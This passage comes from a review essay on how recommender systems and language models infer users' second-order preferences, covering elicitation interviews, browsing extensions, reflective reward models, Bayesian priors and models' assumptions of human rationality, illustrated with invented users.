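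A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. For instance, people's estimates of what goods are worth drift towards irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that they can't precisely define a "reasonable" explanation, and that a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

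Their result about opposites doesn't need that definition. Take any explanation (p, R) that fits a person's behaviour. Reverse all the wants to get −R, and define a planner −p that reverses whatever reward function it receives before passing it to p. The reversals cancel:

$$
(-p)(-R) = p\bigl(-(-R)\bigr) = p(R) = \pi
$$

The new explanation fits the behaviour equally well and is about as simple, since two minus signs hardly lengthen a program in any ordinary programming language. So we can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite by favouring simpler explanations. Exchanging enrichment and temptation is a slightly different operation, but it works for the same reason. A change in the account of how Ana decides cancels out a change in the account of what she wants.

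Asking a user what she wants doesn't automatically avoid the problem, because her ratings and statements are also behaviour, and so part of her policy. An observer still has to assume something about how her words relate to her wants, such as that she usually reports them truthfully.

People infer what others want from what they do all the time, often correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, have decided from his confident manner that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. A friend would settle the question by watching how she plays when she knows what Bob is holding, but would be relying on many beliefs about what people usually want and how they try to get it.

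Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. One example is the belief that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do. Others are Kleinberg and colleagues' decision to identify the user with system 2, and the decision to favor the limit Ana set on Sunday over the clips she opened on Monday. A language model that treats Boris's gossip hour as noise also relies on a normative assumption, though perhaps an unstated one.

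Despite the theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a system infer the rest from enough data. The two-table example supports this hope, since one inequality between λF and λC was enough for the app to choose the right table for Ana. But the same inequality led it to choose the wrong one for Dina, and no amount of clicks and ratings would have revealed the error. Somebody therefore has to justify the assumption on grounds other than clicks and ratings, and decide whom it covers.

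### Why enrichment isn't endorsement

Even if a platform learned every user's enrichment scores correctly, it still wouldn't know their second-order preferences, because enrichment scores rate items, while second-order preferences are about desires. Anwar and colleagues deliberately leave enrichment open, so it can stand for users' stated preferences, their long-term benefit or anything else they "genuinely wish to optimize".

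People's view of whether content is good for them can differ from their view of whether they should want it. Boris might agree that a gossip clip does little for him and still be glad to be someone who enjoys gossip. A news addict might find every article enriching and still wish she could get through breakfast without wanting to read one.

The closest thing in the model to a second-order preference would be a user's attitude to λC, the weight that enrichment carries when they choose. Ana wishes hers were higher, while Boris is happy for his to be low on weeknights, when he has done enough worthwhile things for one day. But the model treats λC as a fixed fact about each user and does not represent how the user feels about it. If Ana and Boris had the same weights and the same scores for every item, the model would steer both away from gossip.

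Enrichment is closer to Watson's notion of valuing than to Frankfurt's second-order volitions. But even as an estimate of Carmen's values it goes too far, because it assigns a number to every clip whether or not she has ever considered what she wants from her evenings.

Anwar and colleagues answer the charge that their system is paternalistic by arguing that any recommender has to choose which of a user's "selves" to serve. They suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and an engagement-based one. They expect people who feel torn between these selves to always choose theirs, because the self that makes the choice is the one that cares about enrichment. Offering the choice is a good idea because users would tell the platform directly which system they want. But the prediction assumes that people are always at their most reflective when they sign up, which seems doubtful.

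### The price of sending a message

People know that recommenders learn from what they do, and some deliberately shape that evidence by skipping a clip they would enjoy to avoid getting many more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how much foresight this takes.

In Shirali's model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 determines for how long. The algorithm recommends items to maximise engagement and updates its estimate of the user's type after each interaction. Some content is more tempting and holds everybody's attention longer, but some users get more out of the less tempting content. By refusing a tempting item, a user signals to the algorithm that they are one of these users, but gives up whatever enjoyment the item would have given.

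Let *r*(good) and *r*(tempting) be the rewards such a user gets from each kind. When enough other people really do prefer the tempting content, the algorithm shows it by default, and refusing it is worthwhile only for a user who looks far enough ahead:

$$
\text{horizon} > \frac{r(\text{good})}{r(\text{good}) - r(\text{tempting})}
$$

The horizon is roughly the number of future interactions the user takes into account. If a woodworking clip is worth 1 to Ana and a gossip clip 0.8, she has to think more than five interactions ahead. If the gossip clip is worth 0.95, she has to think more than twenty ahead, because skipping it gives up nearly as much as a woodworking clip would bring. With a shorter horizon she watches whatever appears, and the algorithm keeps showing her gossip. How far ahead she must look depends on her own tastes, but she has to look ahead at all because the audience contains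 so many people like Boris.

The real burden is probably heavier. Shirali assumes that users know exactly what each kind of content is worth to them and that system 2 controls every decision to engage. Carmen doesn't know this, and Ana tends to lack that control at eleven at night. Successful steering also changes what her record means. If she refuses gossip for a month to steer the recommender, a system that takes her behaviour at face value will infer that she doesn't enjoy it.

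Shirali finds that a small signal requiring slight effort makes steering easier, such as an extra click on a button that only registers lack of interest. If gossip clips hold Ana's attention twice as long as woodworking clips and the effort of clicking is set at 0.1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because she no longer has to communicate only by giving things up. She could tell the system more with a sentence in her own words than with a click.

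## How much more does a system learn when people tell it what they want?

How much a system learns from what people tell it depends on what it is meant to learn. Most researchers have measured whether people's words help a system predict their ratings or choices, because those predictions are easy to check. A few have built systems that help people work out what they want before the feed acts on it.

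### Predicting ratings from words

The traditional way to predict a rating is *collaborative filtering*. As *Enhance Large Language Models as Recommendation Systems with Collaborative Filtering* (2025) explains, this method uses the known preferences of a group of users to predict the unknown preferences of others. If Dina agrees with two hundred other readers about forty books, and most of those readers loved a forty-first, the library app predicts that she will love it too. The app needs no information about what is in the books. It does need Dina's ratings, so it can't predict much about her tastes when she first joins, which is called the *cold start* problem.

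Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared three ways of representing what people like: a grid of which users interacted with which items, free-text profiles, and a table of features that a language model extracted from those profiles. Predictions from text were much better than collaborative filtering at the cold start, when a system has little history to use, and remained competitive as the histories grew. Combining all three worked best. Text is efficient partly because people care about the features of items. A reader who writes "I can't stand love triangles" has expressed a preference that applies to thousands of novels, which an app would need many ratings to infer.

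A language model can use this information without special training. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) tested eight models on three datasets. Given a user's written reviews, the models predicted that user's ratings about as well as matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering that summarises each user and item as a short list of numbers. Reviews of particular items helped more than general descriptions of what the user liked.

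But ratings, like enrichment scores, are about items, so predicting them is not the same as predicting endorsement. Suppose Dina writes, "Five stars. Finished it at 2 a.m. and despised myself." A model that predicts she will give the next book in the series five stars may be exactly right. Her second sentence contains information that no rating could, but using it can improve the model's score on a rating-prediction test only if it changes the predicted number of stars.

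The advantage of concrete reviews could even work against Dina. She is more likely to express a second-order preference in a general remark, such as "I wish I didn't need a happy ending", than in a review of one book. A developer who keeps whatever text best predicts ratings may therefore drop the remarks that are most informative about what she endorses.

### Stating and showing

Ratings at least come from people's own judgement of an item. A record of people's past choices can predict what they will choose better than what they say they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 267 American adults.

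Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, while the screen showed summary statistics such as the average payment. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute writing. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the AI. Part of their pay could depend on a lottery the AI picked, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

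Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices correctly 74% of the time from their earlier choices and 71% of the time from their written instructions. With no information about the person, it was right 65% of the time, so neither source helped much. Two earlier choices from the more difficult pairs were enough to match the accuracy it reached with the written instructions.

Participants varied a lot around this average. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for 27%. Participants were poor judges of which worked better for them. When they had to pick one source for an agent acting on their behalf, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which isn't significantly better than chance.

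The problem seems to be that people find it hard to describe their preferences, not that text can't convey them. Claude also wrote its own instructions for each participant, based on the same 13 choices, and predictions from these were right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and the participants' averaged 239.

Predictions from written instructions fell furthest behind predictions from choices for people with more complicated preferences. To take an invented example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so according to standard economic theory the preference shouldn't change. Each additional pattern of this kind in a participant's choices was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy for predictions from instructions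 and a 2.6-point drop for predictions from choices. Among participants with no such patterns, the two sources did not differ significantly in accuracy.

All of this takes people's later choices as the standard. That is reasonable for lotteries, since few people wish they had a different taste in them, but it would be wrong for Ana. A model that reads her viewing log will predict that she watches gossip tonight, while one that reads "I want to stop watching gossip" may predict that she doesn't. If she does watch it, the log has produced the better prediction, and by this measure Ana has communicated badly. Ellis and Huang recognise this limit and suggest studying cases where people's words and actions differ because of impatience or a wish to look good. They note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

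They also gave agents both kinds of information. When the choices and the instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. If the same difference appeared in a recommender, how often it followed what Ana said over what her log showed would depend partly on which company's model the platform had licensed.

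### An interviewer for the feed

The participants in that experiment had to find the words alone. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had a language model help by asking questions. They argue that people who want a custom feed often fail to foresee the decisions it involves, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a feed of light humour. Their system builds feeds from posts on Bluesky, a social network that lets users create their own ranking algorithms. It works as follows:

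1. The user writes a first description of the feed.
2. The interviewer asks about purpose. One question was what "main job" a post should do for the user, such as giving practical tips or breaking news.
3. It asks which topics belong, including neighbouring ones the user may not have thought of.
4. It asks about other qualities, such as tone, depth and what to keep out.
5. After every answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The interviewer moves on when it judges that it has enough for the current stage.
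6. The language model turns the conversation into a scoring guide, which the user can correct. One prompt then filters out irrelevant posts, and another scores the rest from 0 to 1.

One person asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer learned that they meant northeast Ohio. Another person's two-sentence request for unbiased, reliable news became a page-long final guide that penalized all-caps writing, missing source links and posts urging readers to call their representatives.

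To test the interview, Popowski and colleagues recruited 400 people online. Everyone first described a feed without help. Half then took the interview, while the other half wrote a second description after reading a list of things to consider, such as how they wanted to feel while using the feed. Afterwards, each person saw the top twenty posts from both their feeds side by side and rated them.

Of those who took the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred their original and 23% had no preference. The written list made little difference, with 33% preferring the new feed and 28% the original. The interview raised the share of posts people liked from 50% to 56% and lowered the share they disliked from 28% to 22%. The interview took longer than writing a list, but people didn't find it more mentally demanding.

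The users judged the results themselves, which makes the finding more convincing than a prediction score. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the users' thinking. A language model wrote a detailed guide at the end of the interview, while the comparison group supplied their own text. Ellis and Huang found that a model's description of a person's preferences could beat the person's own description even without a conversation, so some of the benefit may come from better drafting.

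The interview may also have changed the users, since those who had taken it gave lower ratings even to posts in their original feeds. Popowski and colleagues suggest that having to say exactly what they wanted made people more demanding. A contrast effect could also explain the lower ratings, since the original posts may have looked worse next to better ones.

More detail did not always improve the feed. Some people found the interview feed repetitive, and one who had asked for *Star Wars* got less of it because their other requirements excluded too many posts. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it encouraged people to ask for kinds that were scarce.

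For Ana, the question about purpose is the most promising. If she says the feed should help her wind down and get to bed on time, she has given a reason that is relevant to gossip without mentioning it. This is close to what Watson meant by valuing. But the published example questions then move on to subjects and tone, and none is about whether she enjoys anything she would rather not want.

### Explaining examples to a model

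Carmen would struggle with the first step of that interview because she has no complaint about her feed to describe. Psychologists who study *preference construction* argue that this is normal. In unfamiliar situations, people often build a preference as they think, rather than finding one they already have. To help Carmen, a system would have to give her something to react to.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, designed a dialogue on this principle. It produces a *reward model* (a model that scores an AI system's behaviour) for one person. In their main study, the behaviour took place in a simple computer game in which four characters share an orchard, and participants judged whether one of them was behaving respectfully.

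The system first sorts recordings of the game into groups and picks a typical one from each, so that the examples differ. The participant says whether the behaviour in each example is respectful, and why. A language model then suggests which features the participant may be basing their judgement on, and others they might consider. For instance, it might suggest that they care about whether the character stays in its own part of the orchard, and ask whether picking up rubbish matters too. The participant accepts or rejects these suggestions, and can revise their earlier answers if their view has changed.

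In the second half, the system looks for cases it finds hard. For each new recording τ, the language model estimates the probability that the participant would call it respectful, *p*(1 | τ), or disrespectful, *p*(0 | τ). Its uncertainty is:

$$
U(\tau) = 1 - \lvert p(1\mid\tau) - p(0\mid\tau) \rvert
$$

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for one recording, the uncertainty is 0.2. If they are 0.55 and 0.45 for another, the uncertainty is 0.9, so the system asks about the second recording. In principle, the system repeats this until no case is very uncertain, but each participant in the study went through it only once. The finished reward model is a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt.

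Blair and colleagues tried this with 21 people from the University of Waterloo. Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 recordings, and the researchers checked how well the reward model predicted some of those labels. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, was 68%. A version given the participant's explanations but no reflective dialogue scored 59%. A small neural network also scored 59%, even though it was trained on 30 labels from the same person and the dialogue used only four examples. A network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, which suggests that people meant different things by "respectful".

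A second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The dialogue again beat the version without it, by 65% to 53%, but this time a small network trained on 30 labels per person reached 79%. Talking to people reduced the number of labelled examples needed, but ordinary training could do better when it had enough of them.

The gains also have two possible explanations, because participants labelled the recordings after the dialogue. The dialogue may have given the system information about views they already held. Or they may have formed new views during the dialogue, and only the model that had the conversation would have information about those. Both probably happened. Participants said in interviews that their definitions of respect had developed, and several said the model's suggestions had led them to reconsider. For Carmen, this would be the purpose of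 the exercise, though it gives whoever writes the suggestions some influence over what she concludes.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a recommender. It would suit one in an important respect, because participants judge whole sequences of actions. In the orchard, some people cared whether the character collected rubbish before picking apples. Ana could likewise look at three evenings of viewing and say which one she is happy with and why. If she said "this one's fine, because I'd already phoned my sister", a model could learn a policy like those Bratman describes.

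### Reflection between clips

Both of these systems ask for at least ten minutes of a person's time up front. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) instead spread the questions over ordinary browsing. They argue that people's preferences change, that people's behaviour keeps pulling the feed away from what they asked for, and that people forget to visit a settings page.

Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user enters a topic and chooses "See More" or "Avoid", and a language model expands the topic into a list of the kinds of video it covers. As the user scrolls, Compass compares each upcoming video with the list. If a match is uncertain, it asks the user whether the video belongs and uses the answer to revise the list. It also suggests new preferences. For example, it may offer to avoid video games if someone watches several video game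 clips and then dislikes one. From time to time, it summarizes what the user has been watching.

The extension then removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match a "See More" preference, it searches for suitable ones in a background tab, then watches and likes them so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more. If that isn't enough, it inserts videos directly into the feed.

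This avoids the burden of signalling that Shirali described, since Ana could watch gossip while Compass liked woodworking videos on her behalf. But YouTube's record of her evening would include videos she never watched, so anyone inferring her tastes from it would partly be studying the extension's activity.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people, mostly young adults recruited through personal connections. Eight used the full system, and the other seven used a version that made them open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. Each participant could complete up to five half-hour sessions.

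People in the Compass group refined their preferences an average of 11.50 times each, while the comparison group made only one refinement in total, an average of 0.14. One person in the comparison group forgot that the system existed. Videos that matched a "See More" preference made up 49.3% of the videos the Compass group watched and 58.7% of its watch time, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% in the comparison group. The gap narrowed as the comparison group's feeds improved with each session, but it did not close by the end of the study.

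A classifier, rather than the users, identified the videos that the paper describes as content users "wanted to see". It compared a machine-written description of each video with the topics the user had entered. Barua and colleagues applied the same classifier to both groups. They also had participants label 408 pairings of a video with a preference as relevant or irrelevant. Measured against those labels, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.675, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of a classifier's matches that are correct with the share of true matches it finds.

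So 49.3% is a fairly rough estimate of how much of the feed was on topic. Compass could also be expected to do well on this measure, because the extension selected videos by a similar method. A bad video about the Beatles would count as wanted if the user had asked for Beatles history.

The participants' reports of their own experience are more relevant to endorsement, but less striking. The Compass group reported significantly more control over their feeds. They also gave higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and for time well spent, but these differences weren't statistically significant. With only 15 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

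The number of refinements also overstates how much reflection took place. In 76 of the Compass group's 92 refinements, users marked a video as an example or counterexample of a preference. They changed the wording of a preference in only ten. Deciding whether a clip about Roman roads counts as "history facts" takes some attention, but users can do it without considering whether they want to be someone who watches history facts.

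Most of the preferences were about topics, such as New York restaurants and the Champions League. Participants rarely expressed preferences about variety, pace or compulsive use, even though Barua and colleagues had included the summaries partly to help people notice broader patterns. The researchers suspect that questions inside a feed draw people's attention to whatever is on the screen. Asking Ana about gossip while a gossip clip is playing also fails to wait for Watson's cool moment.

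### Wishes about content and wishes about wanting

Researchers often describe natural-language control as a way to serve people's better judgement. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), a system for steering recommenders with typed requests, aims at "reflective or aspirational preferences" that a person's past behaviour doesn't capture. Its example is someone who wants long, thoughtful videos about history but hasn't usually watched them. The request may come from a second-order preference, if this person hopes to become someone who enjoys such videos. But the wording alone doesn't show whether it does, as with Ana and the viewer who is merely bored with gossip.

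Letting people choose values instead of topics would tell a recommender more about why Ana wants a different feed. Popowski and colleagues mention earlier work that lets users combine the values they want, such as authenticity, wisdom or compassion, and ranks posts by how far they express them. But the request is still about posts, and a classifier has to determine which ones qualify. Boris, who likes hearing how other people's lives turn out, might choose compassion and expect to keep his clips, but the classifier might not label a clip about a celebrity's divorce as compassionate.

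If Ana said, "I wish I weren't so drawn to celebrity gossip," a model that predicts ratings would use the sentence only if it improved its predictions. The Bluesky interviewer would probably add gossip to the list of things to avoid. Compass would save an "Avoid" preference called "celebrity gossip". Both the interviewer and Compass would record the topic but not her reason.

The reflective dialogue comes closest to keeping what Ana said, because the whole conversation stays in the scoring model's prompt. If she watches a gossip clip next month, the model can consider her reason when interpreting that. It is unclear whether it would do so correctly, because Blair and colleagues tested how well their model predicted judgements about respect and traffic dilemmas, not how it handled a person who acts against her own wishes.

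A recommender could also ask about this directly when someone removes a topic: "If you watch one of these anyway, should we take it that you've changed your mind?" The bored viewer would say yes. Ana would say no, which would tell the system how much weight to give her behaviour. That is much closer to a second-order preference than any list of topics. None of the three elicitation systems has such a question built in. Carmen has never removed a topic, so she wouldn't see it, and a system that needed her answer would have to ask her out of the blue or guess.

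## How does a model's own judgement enter its picture of the user?

If a recommender has to guess what Carmen would endorse, very little of the guess can come from Carmen. A language model can supply the rest in at least five ways:

- It fills the gaps with what it expects of people in general.
- It assumes that people are rational, or at least consistent.
- It interprets their words and behaviour in its own terms.
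- It suggests answers while it is asking for them.
- It applies principles that its developer trained into it.

None of these involves deciding to overrule anyone, and without them a model could infer almost nothing about a new user. They become substitution when the model's judgement of gossip appears in Carmen's profile as her own.

### What the model expects before Boris says anything

Suppose a model starts from the belief that any given person has a 20% chance of endorsing a gossip habit. Then Boris writes, "Gossip is how I switch off after work." The model judges this remark twice as likely to come from someone who endorses the habit as from someone who doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds the model started with by this ratio:

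$$
\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{remark}\mid\text{endorses})}{\Pr(\text{remark}\mid\text{doesn't})} = \frac{1}{4}\times 2 = \frac{1}{2}
$$

Odds of 1 to 2 are one chance in three. The model has counted the remark as evidence that Boris endorses his habit, but still concludes that he probably doesn't. Only evidence stronger than 4 to 1 would change that conclusion. A model that started with a 60% probability that he endorses it would conclude from the same remark that he probably does.

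| Strength of the evidence for endorsement | Starting from 20% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None (1 to 1) | 20% | 60% |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 to 1 | 50% | 86% |
| 8 to 1 | 67% | 92% |

The model's starting belief, or *prior*, can determine which clip Boris sees. In the earlier example, the ordinary pipeline scored the gossip clip at 2.56 and the woodworking clip at 1.79. Suppose the platform gives endorsement a weight of 2, and the model is 90% sure that Boris endorses woodworking, so that clip now scores 3.59. If the model starts out 20% sure that he endorses gossip, then after his remark the gossip clip scores 2.56 + 0.67 = 3.23 and loses. If it starts out 60% sure, the gossip clip scores 2.56 + 1.50 = 4.06 after the same remark and wins.

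His watch log can't correct the prior, however long it gets, because Ana's log is identical and each further evening leaves the odds unchanged. Carmen has said nothing, so the model's estimate for her is still the 20% it started with.

### How many people endorse it, or how good it is

Suppose a model predicts that 20% of people who watch celebrity gossip every night would say, if asked, that they are glad of the habit. The figure may be an estimate of how viewers would answer, or it may reflect how worthwhile the model takes gossip to be, and the model may not distinguish the two. Much of the writing about celebrity gossip that a model learns from is by people who look down on it, and those who enjoy it seldom write essays in its defence.

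A survey can correct a model's estimate of how many people endorse an activity. If the estimate follows the model's own opinion of the activity, it will tend to be too low for activities with a poor reputation and too high for those with a good one. Suppose 70% of people who watch gossip shows every night endorse the habit, as do 60% of regular opera-goers, with the other opera-goers attending to please a spouse. A model that guessed 20% for gossip shows and 90% for opera would have made errors that match the prestige of each activity.

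A language model's default recommendations may not suit the typical person. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) asked language models to recommend how simulated customers with known preferences should split a budget between two assets, only one of which would pay out. With no information about a customer's past choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever gave the highest expected return, which suits someone who is indifferent to risk. But when earlier researchers gave the same task to real people, the median participant disliked risk and also gave extra weight to the worse outcome, which economists call disappointment aversion.

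The recommendations generally improved as the models saw more choices, up to 125, but the improvement was uneven. GPT-5 learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion, and its recommendations stayed poor for some kinds of customer. So data can weaken a default, but a platform can't assume that it does so equally well for every kind of person. Unlike Boris's log, the experiment also had the advantage that different preferences led to different choices.

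### Judging Boris by people like him

Even if the 20% is accurate, Boris is one of the 20% who endorse the habit, and the model treats him as one of the other 80% until he gives it strong evidence. Brown discusses an objection to this kind of reasoning from Casey Doyle, the philosopher who warned against letting algorithms tell people what they want.

Recommenders, like insurers, draw conclusions about a person from the statistics of a *reference class*, a group of people who share some of that person's features. Doyle compares this to the use of predictive algorithms in criminal law, which critics describe as guilt by membership in a reference class. People feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to generalisations about their group. In Doyle's view, the statistics also leave out the fact that what a person believes, desires and intends is up to them.

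Brown replies that people needn't defer to the algorithm, and also argues that using statistics about similar people can be sensible. Someone deciding whether to have a child might reasonably ask how parents with similar lives and personalities have found parenthood.

This is a good defence of using statistics about oneself. But the would-be parent chooses to consult the figures and then makes up her own mind, whereas a recommender consults them on Boris's behalf and acts on the answer, which is closer to what happens in the courtroom. Still, a court can acquit for lack of evidence, while a feed has to put something at the top, and a mistake there usually wastes one evening. So if a user has said nothing, a base rate is a reasonable place to start.

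Doyle's point has more force once Boris says, "I've thought about it, and I'm glad I watch this stuff." Saying so sincerely comes close to being the endorsement itself. A model that treats the statement as 2-to-1 evidence about a hidden fact and sticks with its prior misinterprets it. The model may still doubt that he is sincere, as it might with Dina, but only because of evidence about him, not because of a low opinion of gossip.

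### When preferences settle nothing

A careful model would sometimes answer that it can't tell. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether four models do this by giving them a person's preferences and asking questions, some of which those preferences didn't settle.

Suppose someone likes pizza best, then sushi, then burgers, then tiramisu. This ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have pizza and tiramisu or sushi and burgers. The first pair contains their favourite and least favourite dishes, so the answer depends on how much more they like one dish than the next, and they haven't told us that.

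The models were nearly always right when the ranking determined which bundle the person would prefer, but when it didn't, they rarely gave the correct answer, "can't decide". With complete rankings, GPT-5.2 gave that answer in 17% of such cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b never did. The models almost always chose the bundle containing the person's favourite item, even when the other bundle had more than twenty items.

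The models said they were making an assumption in at most 17% of responses. They applied the rule without mentioning it in 70% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. When Hosseini and colleagues let the models write code, their answers to these questions were always wrong because they wrote the assumption into the program.

The models' answers depended heavily on how a question was worded. In one task, the models had to say whether an item was among a person's top few choices when a tie made the answer unclear. GPT-5.2 chose "uncertain" 63% of the time. When the question allowed only yes or no, nearly all the models' uncertainty became yes. An engineer who asks "Would this user endorse watching this? Answer yes or no" therefore rules out "uncertain", the right answer for Carmen. Offering that option can also cause errors. When a multiple-choice version of another task included an option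 for insufficient information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began choosing it for questions it had previously answered correctly, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to 33%.

Newer models have since replaced all four, and the study used abstract rankings instead of feelings about one's habits. Preferring the bundle with the favourite item isn't moralistic, either. But a rule is harder to correct when it is unstated, particularly in a written profile, where a guess already looks much like an observation.

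### Expecting people to make sense

The models in that study filled in gaps in people's preferences. Models can also predict that people will behave more rationally than they do.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10, and compared the predictions with what people chose in 9,831 such problems. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the option that paid more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that option, but only at about 0.61 with people's actual choices. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

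People make a similar mistake about each other. Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what someone wanted from their choices, and GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with the inferences people drew from the same choices. This makes the error hard to notice, because a model's account of Ana will sound reasonable to readers even if it assumes she is more sensible than she is.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but later work has found related patterns. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* describes a test of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a game where players guess numbers and do best by anticipating the other players' guesses. The models expected people to be more strategically sophisticated than they are. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes a general explanation, that language models compute what classical theories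 of rational choice recommend and leave out the ways people depart from it. If so, they can stand in for people only where those departures are small. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reasoned before answering made more rational choices, but their choices still differed from people's in important ways. More reasoning may therefore improve a model's own choices without improving its predictions of what someone else would choose.

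Models don't choose by classical rationality alone, because context also sways them. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had twelve models choose between a standard and a premium version of the same product, such as a jar of jam. Describing the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, rather than a routine errand, made the average model more than twice as likely to pick the premium version. People respond to such cues in the same direction and, according to the theory being tested, do so because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. A model can thus make a human-looking choice through a different process, so asking "what would I want in her place?" is an unreliable way for it to work out what Ana wants.

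A recommender that assumes users are rational can favour or discount their second-order preferences, depending on whether it applies that assumption to their stated goals or their behaviour. If the model treats Ana's viewing as rational, it infers that she watches gossip because she has weighed it up and wants it, and it dismisses her regret. If it instead treats her stated goals as rational, it filters out her viewing as noise. Both readings explain away a real inconsistency between Ana's viewing and her goals.

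### Choices that don't fit

*More Than What Was Chosen* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that deliberately applies a standard of consistency. The paper starts from the idea that people's choices are noisy. For example, someone who always watches romance and fantasy films might one day watch an action film because of a promotion, or the viewer might be someone else using the account. Park and colleagues define *coherent preference* as a preference for items that fit a person's earlier behaviour, and they train a language model on it alongside revealed preference.

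One study paired each purchase in a set of Amazon records with two random items the person hadn't bought. A language model wrote a reason why each item might suit that person and scored the fit from 1 to 7. The model found no logical explanation for roughly 30% of the purchases. In each of five product categories, the higher-scoring random item outscored the purchase in 32% to 40% of cases.

These scores then affect what the recommender learns from each purchase. A weight between 0 and 1 multiplies the advantage that training would otherwise give to the item the person bought:

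$$
w = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{bought}}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{bought}}^2+\sigma_{\text{other}}^2}}\right)
$$

Each *μ* is an item's score after a second, smaller model has adjusted it, each *σ* is the uncertainty in that score, and Φ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. If both items fit equally well, the weight is 0.5. It falls when the purchase fits worse than the item the person didn't buy. In practice the correction was small, with average weights between about 0.47 and 0.53 when a purchase was compared with the better-scoring alternative.

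The method worked by the usual standards. It predicted people's next purchases better than about twenty other systems on most measures. In a live trial, customers clicked on 15.0% of its recommendations, compared with 9.3% for a conventional system. The conventional system was a weak baseline, since random recommendations got 9.9%. A better comparison is a language model that also explained its recommendations but lacked the correction. It got 13.6%, although it ran for only about two weeks.

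Discounting odd choices can help to predict clicks and purchases, but that doesn't mean the discounted choices were less genuine. Suppose Ana watches gossip for a month and then spends one evening on woodworking. The woodworking doesn't fit her history, so a system that gives less weight to incoherent choices would learn less from it. Yet it may be the only evening of the month that she would endorse. People's records will be incoherent while they are trying to change.

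Park and colleagues compared the scores with those of human raters and found substantial agreement, with a correlation of 0.71. But the raters were judging other people's shopping, so their agreement is evidence that the model's scores reflect an ordinary view of which purchases fit together. It doesn't show whether the puzzling purchases were mistakes, which only the customers could have said.

### Motives in the model's words

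Even a model that takes a user's choices at face value has to describe them, and its wording can imply a judgement. Boris's log fits *spends an hour on celebrity news*, *unwinds with celebrity news* and *loses an hour to celebrity news*. A system that later uses the profile to rank his feed will rank it differently depending on which description the profile contains.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built a system that tries to infer people's motives from what they do on a computer. It groups observations of a person's activity and asks a language model what might explain each group. It then treats the answers as new observations and repeats the process, drawing broader conclusions at each level. For example, it aims to get from "Amy uses Overleaf to write her paper" to something like the conclusion that she prefers this editing software because it makes her feel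 like a serious academic.

Raters scored the descriptions on a scale from −3 to 3. Zhao and colleagues' system averaged 1.17 for depth, while an earlier system that stayed closer to the facts averaged −0.37. An assistant that used the deeper insights was significantly better at addressing people's underlying needs. But raters found the deeper descriptions somewhat less accurate, with an average of 1.30 compared with 1.72 for the earlier system, though both scores are respectable.

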